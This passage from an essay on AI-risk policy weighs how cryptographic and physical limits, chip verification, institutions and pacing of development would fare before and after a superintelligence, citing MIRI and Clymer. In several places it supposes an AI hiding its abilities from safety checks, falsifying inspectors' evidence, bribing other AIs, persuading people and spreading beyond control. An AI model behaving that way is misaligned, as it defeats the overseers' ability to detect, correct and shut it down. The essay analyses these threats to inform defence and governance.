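Other limits are only conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis looked like a limit for about 25 years. Defenders can leave a margin in case such a conjecture is wrong. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude's attack on HAWK, which took about 60 hours of AI work, cut the number of steps needed to break the smallest version from about 2^64 to 2^38, which is within easy reach. For the next size up, the number fell from 2^150 to 2^108, a reduction of more than four trillion times, but the attack remains impractical.

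Few other protections can have a margin like that. Lengthening a key takes almost no extra computation, but no government can build a trillion times as many hospitals. People also don't know how to express the strength of a treaty or an official's scepticism as a number of steps, so they can't tell how large a margin would be enough.

Physical limits also slow down anyone who wants to build something. MIRI concedes that thinking 10,000 times as fast doesn't let a civilisation develop technology 10,000 times as fast, because it has to wait for tests. Factories also take time to build. Growing from one kilogram of self-copying machinery to a billion tonnes takes about 40 doublings, which gives people decades to notice if each doubling takes a year, but less than six weeks if each takes a day.

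MIRI answers that a superintelligence would plan carefully, as the designers of space probes do, and so need few tests. It would also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and multiply quickly. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes under ideal conditions. At that rate they would double 40 times in about 13 hours, though they would run out of food long before reaching a billion tonnes.

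The proven limits hold against a jump of any size. But physical limits fail as a general defence once an AI can design something that works after very few tests and multiplies faster than people can find and destroy it. Nobody knows how large a jump that would take. It would be smaller in biology, where self-copying organisms already exist, than for robots that have to mine their own metal.

### Stopping it from being built

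Pacing and verification avoid much of this problem because they have to work against the companies and governments that might build a superintelligence, and the weaker AIs helping them, rather than against the superintelligence itself. For example, an inspector counting chips in 2028 has to catch a government that is hiding some, and inspectors have caught governments hiding things before.

Some of the strongest proponents of the bypass argument accept this. MIRI wants governments to prepare an "off switch", meaning the systems and chain of command they would need to shut down leading AI projects or ban them. Clymer considers a long, coordinated pause the best outcome if people can arrange it, but doesn't favour an immediate halt. People who expect superintelligence to defeat every defence have especially strong reason to value protections that work before it exists.

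The reply fails if AI jumps from a permitted level to superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Under a scheme that adds up computing time once a month, a jump that takes less than a month could escape notice. Constant monitoring could cut the detection delay to minutes, but only at sites inspectors know about. A single training run could also overshoot. If a company tried to build an AI at the level of top human experts and got one far beyond it, tests might not reveal the mistake until after training had finished.

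The ceiling on permitted capability should be below the dangerous level by more than the largest jump a company might make by accident between two safety checks. More frequent checks during training would allow a higher ceiling, as long as the AI couldn't hide its abilities from them. Rapid progress makes the margin needed harder to estimate, because one based on last year's training runs may be too small for this year's.

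### Before and after superintelligence

What the protections could still do afterwards depends on whether the superintelligence is misaligned or follows its owner's orders.

| Protection | Before superintelligence | After a misaligned one exists | After an obedient one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences | Stop or delay criminals and weaker rogue AIs | May delay it, especially where proven limits apply | Protect people from its owner's rivals, and perhaps from its owner |
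| Verification | Shows whether anyone is building it | Of little use if it can falsify the evidence | Shows whether its owner keeps to agreed limits |
| Institutions | Decide whether to build it | Useful only if they can still shut it down | Decide who may give it orders |
| Pacing | Prevents or postpones it | Too late, except to stop others from being built | Delays still more capable AI |

Pacing has to come first, because a ban on training is too late once a misaligned superintelligence is free. Verification depends on timing almost as much, because inspectors rely on records, sensors and other AIs, all of which a superintelligence might corrupt.

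If a superintelligence does what its owner says, institutions could matter even more than they did before it existed. The main danger would then be the owner, and courts or legislatures might still prevent one person from taking control if they had already secured a share of authority over the AI. They would have little influence over a misaligned superintelligence that no longer needed anybody's permission.

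Defences have the best chance of helping against a misaligned superintelligence, but only for a while and only if it isn't too far ahead. The most dependable are probably those that no AI has to run. A stored mask doesn't rely on an AI that a superintelligence could bribe. A superintelligence also can't send commands to a water pump with no network connection, though it could persuade someone to operate the pump for it.

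That delay might be valuable if people had just made a mistake. Clymer describes a "recovery phase" after a company hands decisions about AI development to its AIs, when human researchers might still regain control if they discover that they were wrong to trust the AIs. Secure data centres and manual controls could lengthen this phase by making it harder for the AIs to spread. But if the AIs were already improving quickly, people would have to notice the mistake and correct it before the next jump.
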